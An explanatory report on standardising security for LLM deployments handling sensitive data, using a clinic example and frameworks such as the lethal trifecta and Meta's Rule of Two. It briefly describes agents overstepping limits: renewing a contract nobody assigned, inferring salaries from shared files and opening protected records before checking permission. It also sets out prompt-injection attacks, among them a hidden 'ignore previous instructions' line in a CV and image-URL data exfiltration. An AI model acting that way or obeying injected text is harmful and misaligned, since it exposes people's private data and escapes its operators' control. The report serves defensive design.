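# Whether safe practices for deploying LLM tools on sensitive data can be standardised

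## What an LLM deployment consists of, and what standardising its safety could mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. On its own, it cannot read a company's customer records or send an email. To make it useful, organisations build LLM integrations, which are products or internal tools in which developers connect the model to data, users or other software. Examples include a help desk, a search tool for internal documents and an assistant that files expense claims.

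Many of these integrations handle medical files, payroll or client correspondence, and the chief worry is that private data will reach people who aren't authorised to see it. Developers would like established practices to follow, as they have for storing passwords or handling web forms. Whether such practices are possible depends partly on how similar the integrations are, and partly on what "standard" means, since people use the word for anything from a shared vocabulary to a compulsory safeguard.

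### The path text takes

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives the simplest description of an integration, with four components: the user, the application, the model and an external resource such as a web page. The application joins an instruction to some data to form the prompt, which is the whole text that goes into the model. In a working product, the application builds the prompt in stages.

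An LLM's input usually begins with the developer's instructions, called the "system prompt", which set the model's role. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives a typical opening line, which tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant. The user's message follows. Many applications then search company files or the web for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model processes all of this input and returns text.

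An LLM only produces text, so it needs other software to use a tool. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* describes the process. A dispatch program scans the model's output for a sign that it needs an outside resource, such as a database, and extracts the details of the request. It passes these to an internal gateway that serves only that resource. The gateway checks that the user may make the request, validates the input, contacts the resource and validates the reply. The dispatch program then inserts the result into the prompt, and the model runs again. Eventually the application displays the final output, uses it to fill in part of a web page or, more dangerously, runs it as a command without human supervision.

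An agent is an LLM system that runs this loop by itself, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that handles business-trip receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

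The harness is the software that passes text to the model, runs its tool calls and keeps it working through a task. Even this term has no settled meaning. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses it for the connecting software, whereas Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's tool uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction,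 although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the recruiter's tool. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the chat box. Both work because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and catalogued the ways an attacker can deliver the instructions. The attacker can leave them on a web page or in a code repository for a search to fetch, email them to somebody whose assistant processes the inbox, or trick users into pasting them in themselves. The instructions can work even when people can't see them. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on a web page affected the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser.

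*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) considers such text an attack because its source directs the system without legitimate authority to do so. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice, defines prompt injection more broadly. Its 2026 definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), also covers a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so a user can cause a prompt injection by accident.

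### Deployment context

The CV trick wastes one of a recruiter's interview slots. A similar line of text could do far more harm if the same model had access to payroll. Deployment context means the facts about one integration that determine its risk: the data it can reach, who can put text in front of it, what it can do or send, and who oversees it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has different data access, and different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

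OpenAI turns these facts into questions for a security team. Which systems and credentials become reachable? Which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be difficult to detect afterwards? Which low-trust inputs can influence the agent's plan? What independent limit still holds if the agent makes a mistake or is manipulated? OpenAI also asks who runs the harness and where, because that determines how the organisation and its supplier divide responsibility.

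Developers can easily overlook people who supply text to the model without having a login. NIST distinguishes "query access", the ability to submit questions to the system, from "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in. Staff, customers and the public may all have query access. An employer knows its staff and can discipline them, but they are not all entitled to see the same files. Customers have accounts, but each is entitled to see only their own records. On an open website, anyone may be using the chatbot.

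People who write documents, such as job applicants, suppliers who send invoices, and strangers with an email address, have resource control even if they never log in to anything. *Practical LLM Security Advice* (2025), by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses before release, points out that if a tool retrieves passages from a user's inbox, anyone who can email that user can write into its document store. David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (August 2023) describes a more harmful example involving an imagined bank assistant. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference field. When the customer later asks whether they are spending more this month, the model reads through the transactions, and the hidden text makes it send the customer's money to the attacker.

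The roles also overlap. A customer who uploads a PDF may not have written it, and an employee who copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat box passes on text a stranger wrote. The category that matters for security is therefore untrusted content, meaning any text reaching the model that someone outside the organisation's control could have written.

### Sensitive data and the ways it gets out

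OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* defines sensitive information to include personal identifying information, financial details, health records, confidential business data, security credentials and legal documents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds internal source code and operational details. Credentials are a special case because a leaked password can give access to more data.

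Exfiltration, moving private data to someone not entitled to it, is the escape that gets the most attention. An injected instruction can make an email assistant forward messages to an attacker's inbox. A less noticeable method is to make the model include an image in its answer, with a web address that points to the attacker's server and has private text encoded in it. The user's browser fetches the image automatically, without a click, and the attacker reads the text from the server's log. NVIDIA's red team noted that researchers had known of this method since mid-2023 and that it still turned up in applications.

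Even without an attacker, data can reach a colleague who has no right to see it. The red team commonly saw three causes in RAG systems. In some, the permissions were wrong in the original store and were copied along with the documents. In others, the tool copied the documents using an account with very broad reading rights, and the copy did not keep the original restrictions. In the rest, the permissions had changed at the source but not yet in the copy. In each case, an employee can ask an ordinary question and get an answer from a file they are not supposed to open.

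The model provider is a third recipient. OpenAI notes that prompts, retrieved text and tool results may go to whoever hosts the model, even when a company runs the harness on its own machines. Whether that is a leak depends on the contract and the law covering the data, and probably on whether anyone in the company knew it was happening.

There is also sound but conflicting advice about logs. NVIDIA recommends recording the text that triggered each tool call, the parameters, the result and how the result was added to the prompt. David C suggests that developers may need to log the model's full input and output to spot attacks. Such a log is a second copy of the sensitive data, often accessible to different people from the original. OpenAI warns that stored prompts can create privacy obligations, and advises keeping the record of decisions while reducing or masking the content.

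### Reach, blast radius and least privilege

Two measures from OpenAI help compare deployments. Reach is the data and systems a deployment can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send data to. Blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. A system prompt instruction to keep records private, for example, does not count as an enforced control, because the model may not follow it.

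OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reach is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve every message before it goes out would shrink the blast radius but barely change the reach, because the agent has still read the records and they may get out by another permitted path. OpenAI therefore adds another measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another independent decision. Disclosure counts as severe on this measure because nobody can reliably undo it.

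Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. OpenAI extends the principle to time, so that access ends when the task does. Least privilege directly limits the data an agent can reach, so an agent that can open only today's ten cases cannot leak the archive, whatever goes wrong later.

A list of permissions does not always capture what a task needs, though. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. Even if the vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody assigned it to do.

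### Guidance, standards, controls and law

Guidance is advice that nobody has to follow. NIST, for example, describes its catalogue of attacks on AI systems as "voluntary guidelines". A standard, in the strict sense, is a document that a standards body has adopted through a formal process, usually with requirements specific enough to check a product against. The European standards body ETSI has one on baseline cyber security for AI systems, TS 104 223, and David C's 2025 post is guidance arranged to match it. Drafts do not count as standards. OpenAI cites a proposal on agent authentication written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, and labels it a work in progress and not a standard. OWASP (2026) announced that its community project had received an "Agent Control Standard" as a donation, but the name alone does not show who recognises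 the document or who must comply with it.

A control is a safeguard, such as a login check, an approval step or a block on outgoing connections. Guidance can recommend a control, and a standard can require it of anyone who claims to conform. Law binds organisations whether or not they have agreed to it, and a court or regulator can penalise a breach. Law often specifies a result, such as keeping personal data secure, and lets organisations choose the controls.

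### Four senses of "standardise"

In the weakest sense, standardising safety means adopting common terms, with shared definitions and measurements. Ordinary software security uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers and describes each type of software flaw. Entry 441 covers the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Two companies can agree that a flaw belongs under entry 441 and still disagree about how to fix it. OWASP maps its 2026 list of LLM risks to CWE, and NIST's catalogue gives indirect prompt injection its own identifier. Measurement is less advanced. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agent systems resist prompt injection.

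A common procedure is more demanding, since every deployer has to work through the same questions, though their answers may differ. In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, developers check each part of a system for six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and gaining unauthorised privileges. Developers of a payroll system and an online game can both apply STRIDE properly and end up with quite different safeguards.

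A conditional rule sets a limit that applies only to deployments with specified properties. In business software, for example, a program that fetches restricted records for someone must first check that this person may see them. NVIDIA applies the same rule to LLMs, allowing a model to query a company database only when the user is authorised to see those records. The rule does not apply to a chatbot that answers from a public help page, because it fetches no restricted records.

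In the strongest sense, standardising safety means using a fixed control, the same safeguard in every deployment. The defence against SQL injection is a model example. In this attack, someone types database code into an input such as a website's search box, and the database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text. A hospital and a shoe shop use the same technique, and neither has to assess how sensitive its data is or who its visitors are first.

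Even parameterised queries are conditional, since they are useful only in software that queries a database. Conditional rules and fixed controls therefore differ in degree, according to how much a developer has to find out about a particular deployment before knowing what to build.

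## Why the same model can be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another

Parameterised queries protect a hospital and a shoe shop equally well because a database engine carries out instructions but only stores or compares data. David C argues that LLM developers cannot copy this fix, because a model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

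Developers try to add the distinction afterwards by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, putting markers around outside text to label it as data, and running detectors over incoming documents. These measures make attacks harder, but the technology still has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never become rare in the same way.

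*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a related claim about current models, which turn every token into a list of numbers and use the same numerical space for a developer's command and a stranger's email. Such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data. However, the proof does not establish how often prevention would fail, and most organisations would happily use a model that an attacker could fool only once in a billion attempts. The proof also would not apply to a new architecture with a real boundary between instructions and data.

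Such a boundary might not be enough anyway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, and notes that hostile data can do harm even when the agent ignores every instruction in it. For example, an agent could copy a false account number from an invoice into an otherwise legitimate payment.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) rejects the idea that injections are instructions hidden in data. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, and its legitimacy depends on whether the department head actually approved the refund. An assistant that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

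One study tested two injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They received only the emails, which did not state what the user had authorised.

### A deputy that outsiders can confuse

David C suggests thinking of an LLM as a confused deputy, the privileged program described in CWE entry 441. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Engineers let Tymshare's compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote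 it, using a permission that the user did not have.

In Hardy's example, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. Nobody changed it, but it became wrong when the engineers widened the compiler's rights. Something similar happens when a company takes a model that has been answering questions about its website and connects it to payroll. The model is the same, but anyone who can fool it can now get much more.

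Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has its own for the statistics file, so it never has to work out whose authority it is using. David C argues that a model is "inherently confusable" because no equivalent fix inside the model will reliably separate the developer's instructions from a stranger's.

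*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which agents make the old problem worse. An agent's decisions depend on the wording of its prompt and partly on chance. Its authority comes through a chain of people, companies, programs and other agents. The hostile request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

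David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model could do as much damage as one with direct access to the model's tools. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without an LLM for that job.

### Four layers, one of which is the model

In a March submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness, and the environment, which determines the files and network addresses the agent can reach. Most security testing concentrates on the model, but Anthropic argues that the harness and the environment do more to determine what happens when something goes wrong. A prompt injection may fool the same model in the same way in two deployments, but it can do more damage where the model has broad access to files and a store of passwords than in a sealed environment with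 a few narrow tools.

A company that sells models has an interest in directing attention to the other three layers, which its customers often control. But a government researcher, Martin R, had made much the same point years before in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a National Cyber Security Centre post from August 2023. He wrote that "no model exists in isolation" and suggested putting a rules-based system on top of the model to stop damaging actions even when a prompt calls for them.

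The layers also protect in different ways. Training and detectors lower the chance that an injection works, while tool permissions limit what a successful injection can do. Network restrictions can stop data from leaving, whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, but the potential damage has grown because people give agents more access.

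The environment varies widely across Anthropic's own products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Code works on a programmer's own machine, inside a sandbox that blocks network access by default, and asks the programmer to approve exceptions. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The last two differ largely because of who uses them. Programmers can usually read a command and judge whether to allow it, but many office workers cannot, so asking for their approval would protect them much less.

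### A clinic assistant in three deployments

Imagine a clinic that uses one model for three assistants. The manuals assistant answers staff questions about published equipment manuals. The records assistant answers staff questions about patients. The inbox assistant reads incoming email, and can open patient records and send replies. Suppose an attempted prompt injection has a 1% chance of fooling the model in each assistant.

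Anyone with an email address can attack the inbox assistant. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 50% for 69 emails, 63% for 100, and over 99.99% for 1,000. With 1,000 emails, the attacker can expect about ten successes.

A model that resists 99% of attacks can still be unsafe if it reads emails, because an attacker can send many of them for almost nothing. If a better model cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker could get back to roughly the same odds by sending ten times as many. To keep the chance of any attack succeeding below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the clinic would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

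Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. If the assistant always responds to a particular email in the same way, sending a thousand copies amounts to a single attempt. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve. In one test that Anthropic reports, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula, which assumes independence, overstates the risk in that case by predicting about 9.5%, perhaps because some attacks stay difficult even after repeated tries. The risk still rose at least fiftyfold.

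A malicious email could make the inbox assistant look up a patient's notes and send them to the attacker. The assistant can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Meta's "Rule of Two" is meant to prevent this combination, known as the "lethal trifecta".

The manuals assistant has the same 1% failure rate. To attack it, someone would have to plant text in a manual. If the assistant read planted text 1,000 times, about ten attempts would succeed, but none would disclose a patient record, because the assistant cannot open any. At worst, it would give a bad answer, which could still matter if the question was how to sterilise an instrument. The assistant is therefore safe only in the sense that it keeps the clinic's records private, and even that depends on how staff use it. If a nurse pastes a patient's details into a question, the prompt contains private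 data even though nobody has changed the assistant's permissions.

The records assistant doesn't read email from strangers, but injection is still possible because patient files can contain letters written by outsiders. The clinic's own staff may be the bigger problem. Suppose the clinic connected the assistant through an account that can read every file. A receptionist, who is entitled to see only appointment times, asks why a patient keeps cancelling. The assistant finds the explanation in the psychiatrist's notes and tells her.

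*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user who lacks permission to access it, using the agent's own permission. The receptionist's question meets this condition even if the injection rate is zero. The remedy is close to Hardy's. The search tool should use the receptionist's permissions instead of its own, so that the psychiatrist's notes stay closed even if the model is confused.

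Job roles don't always determine who may see what, though. Access may depend on whether a patient has consented, whether a manager has approved a request or which version of a policy is in force. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested whether agents can work out what is allowed in such cases. They built 100 pairs of simulated office situations. In nearly every pair, both situations involved exactly the same request, which was permitted in one and forbidden in the other. The agent had to find the deciding fact in the organisation's records. To pass, it had to complete the permitted work and do nothing forbidden, including reading a file too early.

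The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the time. Across all 11, 78.3% of the violations in the forbidden situations came from agents opening a protected record before checking whether they were allowed to. Many of those agents correctly refused the request, but only after reading the file. The researchers chose tasks partly by trying them on models, so the scores do not measure how often leaks happen in real offices.

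The two leading models, GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, had almost the same overall score. On tasks where agents could read freely and needed permission only for actions, Gemini passed 94.8% and GPT 50.9%. On tasks where reading itself needed permission, Gemini passed 10.3% and GPT 72.2%. A clinic that looked only at the overall scores would see no reason to prefer either model, even though its records assistant would need permission to read.

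### Harm without an attacker

The receptionist's question led the assistant past a permission that should have stopped it, but Anthropic describes a case in which no such permission exists. An agent has no access to the human resources system, but it works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters from shared storage, all of which it is entitled to read. No attacker is involved and nothing malfunctions. The usual US government definition of a security incident is difficult to apply here because it refers to events "without lawful authority".

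Least privilege is less effective here because no single file contains the sensitive fact. The company could move the offer letters, but someone would first have to realise that offer letters and budgets together reveal salaries. An agent that searches widely is more likely to make this kind of connection, and people often want it to search widely.

If the agent was allowed to read every document, it isn't obvious what it did wrong. One answer comes from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), which proposed that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its setting. On this view, privacy is different from secrecy. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has lost no privacy, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling their employer.

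*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. A description that omits one of these is ambiguous. For instance, "The assistant shares test results" could describe good care or a serious breach.

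The norms are open to criticism, and Nissenbaum judges them partly by the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality protects others as well as the patient, because patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid treatment, which can endanger everyone around them. But the purpose of protecting health can also count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials so that they can contain it.

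The theory applies to inferred facts. Nissenbaum repeats a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest tells people at a party that the first person whose confession he heard admitted to a murder. A guest then mentions that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that the guest is the murderer, though neither remark reveals this on its own. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, common among data companies, that a company that obtained the original facts properly may treat whatever it infers from them just as freely. If norms of medical confidentiality apply to a heart condition, they still apply when a company deduces the condition from someone's weight and exercise habits.

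By the same reasoning, a salary that an agent calculates from a budget is still salary information. Nissenbaum also suggests that ordinary data may deserve tighter limits once people know what it can reveal. For the clinic, that might mean treating a list of appointments with a cancer specialist as carefully as a diagnosis.

### Whether good practice can still be general

Practices can be general even though risk depends on context and every context is different. Assessing the three clinic assistants required the same questions about data, access and outgoing messages, and the same formula for repeated attacks, and only the answers differed. A dosing table is general in the same way, although it gives different doses to patients of different weights.

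This is a strong argument against giving every deployment the same settings. If the clinic restricted the manuals assistant as tightly as the inbox assistant needs, staff would lose a useful tool without any gain in patient privacy. If it gave the inbox assistant the same settings as the manuals assistant, strangers could obtain records. In all three deployments, however, developers should never rely on the model's obedience as the only protection for sensitive data.

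David C describes a rule that takes context into account, which came from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The inbox assistant could therefore not open records while reading a stranger's email, because a stranger may not open them. The records assistant would have the receptionist's access when answering the receptionist, and the manuals assistant would work as before. However, the inbox assistant could no longer answer a patient's emailed question about a test result unless the clinic had some other way to confirm who was asking. The rule also doesn't help in the salary case, where the user and the agent were both entitled to read the documents.

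Contextual integrity can work in a similar way. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes how Barth and colleagues turned the theory into formal logic. Their framework is general and takes norms as input, and they took theirs from legislation. Nissenbaum adds that an access system for a single hospital has a manageable number of norms, because the setting limits the kinds of people and information involved. A clinic could probably list most of its own norms.

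The harder problem is that some of the necessary information may be missing. Anthropic points out that an agent often cannot see the facts that determine whether its shortcut is resourceful or unwanted. Whether its behaviour counts as a failure depends on the deployment, the user's real intention and the consequences, "none of which a definition can fix in advance". According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), laws do not always match the norms people live by, and collecting users' preferences may miss the shared, ethical side of privacy. *Say Something Else* (2026) adds that people often disagree about what violates privacy, and concludes that fixed filters alone are inadequate for LLM agents. A rule telling developers to allow only "appropriate" disclosures would apply to every deployment, but developers would still have to decide which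 disclosures are appropriate.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state the problem of missing information precisely. Suppose two refund requests look identical to an agent, but the department head approved one and an attacker invented the approval in the other. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so any policy that reduces one increases the other.

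This limits fixed rules only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether such cases arise depends on the deployment and on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in a system that the attacker cannot alter, it can pay the employee and refuse the attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect fully autonomous agents to keep meeting claims they cannot check, because attackers can invent new stories indefinitely and each verification method covers only some of them.

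Zhao and Lin found that supplying part of the missing context, by telling models which rules apply, can greatly improve their performance. In a separate experiment, they gave four models 12 tasks in which reading certain information required permission. Without help, the models' success rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. When given a short checklist that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions held, all four models succeeded at least 97% of the time.

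Each checklist worked equally well for permitted and forbidden requests, as a general procedure must. However, someone who already knew which policy governed the task had to write each one. A standard could require every clinic to give its assistant such a checklist, but only the clinic could specify that a receptionist needs a psychiatrist's approval before opening the notes.

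## General rules and designs that take the deployment into account

Zhao and Lin's checklists depended on local knowledge, but security researchers have proposed rules that need much less. Under these rules, a developer answers a few coarse questions about a deployment, such as whether the model will read text from strangers, and the answers determine which limits apply. Other researchers have designed software that enforces such limits even when a prompt injection succeeds.

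### The lethal trifecta

The simplest rule comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an external channel that could carry data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the attacker fools the model.

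Developers can easily overlook one of these capabilities. An email tool provides both private data and untrusted content. External communication includes loading an image or offering a link the user might click, as well as sending messages.

Users can also create the combination after a tool's developers have finished, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. Willison notes that suppliers have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data leaves. They cannot do that for a set of tools that a user has assembled. He also distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

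The trifecta rule restricts only deployments that have all three capabilities. It lets a shop's public chatbot with no customer data read anything and write to anyone. But the rule covers only data theft, so it doesn't address an injected instruction that deletes a clinic's appointment book, which does a lot of damage without sending any data out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover that kind of damage. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

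- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance.

The limit applies per session because an injection acts through the context window, the text that the model is working from, and each new session starts with a fresh one. An agent can read web pages in one session and work on the payroll in the next, as long as nothing a stranger wrote carries over. If it saves a summary of the web pages and loads it in the payroll session, it may bring the injection back.

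Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties in one session must not act autonomously. It must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with access to the internet but not to anything sensitive. It then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the context window. If the agent could communicate again after reading internal files, an instruction from one of those pages could make it send the files out.

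### The clinic's inbox assistant under the rule

The clinic's inbox assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, opens patient records and sends replies. The clinic can remove any one of these properties, but what it loses depends on which one it removes.

A clinic could stop the assistant from reading untrusted text. Meta suggests accepting email only from trustworthy senders, but the assistant would then handle messages between colleagues and ignore new patients, the people who most often need a reply. Filtering email would also not be enough, because patient records contain letters from outsiders. For a hypothetical coding agent, Meta proposes filtering every source by its author, but to do the same, a clinic would have to know who wrote each page in each file.

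Alternatively, the clinic could cut off the assistant's access to private data. The assistant could still tell people the opening hours or how to register, but not when their appointments are. It would also have to handle each email in a new session, without seeing the rest of the mailbox, because patients' emails contain medical details.

The third option is to let the assistant read everything and draft replies, but have a receptionist send them. Most clinics would probably choose this, because the assistant can still help with every kind of message. But the clinic loses much of the labour saving. If it gets 200 emails a day and each draft takes a minute to check properly, checking takes more than three hours. The software must also stop drafts from loading images, or private data could leak as soon as the receptionist opens a draft.

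Meta treats an agent as lacking property C if a person validates its messages. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from giving an agent all three properties and relying on the exception for human approval, since the patients' privacy depends on the receptionist's review in both cases.

### When people approve without looking

Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that tired or overloaded reviewers can make the same mistake, and that even a vigilant person may miss an attack, because an injection can make the assistant encode private data in characters that do not show on the screen. Checking is even harder for someone who hears the draft read aloud by a smartwatch.

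Even an imperfect reviewer reduces the risk considerably. If the receptionist overlooks one malicious draft in 20, the assumed 1% chance that an injection succeeds falls to 0.05%. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak falls from near certainty to about 39%, which few clinics would consider safe.

Meta concedes that people will want agents that run in the background, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective, and that the Rule of Two suits these agents poorly. It is researching whether "oversight agents" could give the approval instead. An attacker would then have to fool two models instead of one, which is harder but not impossible. The Rule of Two is appealing because it holds even when a model fails, and relying on a model to grant approvals would undermine this.

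### Deciding what is untrusted or sensitive

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison, in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), welcomed the rule in November but soon objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He thought an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

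Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but it relies on a broad meaning of "sensitive". To decide whether an agent has property B, a developer has to judge whether anything the agent can alter matters, not just look for personal data. An appointment book with the names removed would still be sensitive, because if the agent deleted it, the clinic wouldn't know when to expect patients.

Deciding which data is untrusted takes the same kind of judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that searches the company's own documents. They rate the risk of an injection in those documents as low, partly because the company could probably identify the employee responsible, but they assume that the documents do not include product reviews. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, they trust the leaflets because regulators supervise the pharmaceutical industry closely.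 Both judgements seem reasonable, but they depend on knowing the business. If the shop later added reviews to the search index, the risk rating would change.

A developer who classifies everything correctly will still not prevent every harm. An assistant that cannot send or change anything can still mislead the person reading its answer. For example, a hostile email could make the clinic's assistant misreport a patient's dose to a doctor. Meta says that the Rule of Two does not protect against such misinformation. The rule is best seen as a minimum, and Meta describes it as a supplement to least privilege and other ordinary precautions.

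### Six patterns for building agents

While the Rule of Two restricts which capabilities an agent has, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues restrict how its parts work together, so that a product can sometimes read hostile text and still act. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so agents that follow their six design patterns cannot do arbitrary tasks.

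The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive of these designs. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result, so the agent can do only what its developers anticipated. For example, a customer who asks about an order gets a link to it, and nothing in the order can influence the model.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, it plans to read the calendar and then email Doe. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another email to the plan, but it can change the content of the email to Doe.

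The map-reduce pattern suits large sets of documents. To find this month's invoices, for example, the agent gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can make its own copy answer yes, as a forged invoice could anyway, but it can't affect how the other copies classify their files.

Willison's dual-LLM pattern uses two models so that the one with tools never reads untrusted text. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the text. When the quarantined model finds, say, an email address, the privileged model receives only a placeholder for it, and ordinary software fills in the real address when it runs the tool. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a computer program.

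The context-minimisation pattern deals with hostile users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message. The model then writes its reply from the query results alone, so the reply isn't directly influenced by the customer's attempt at persuasion.

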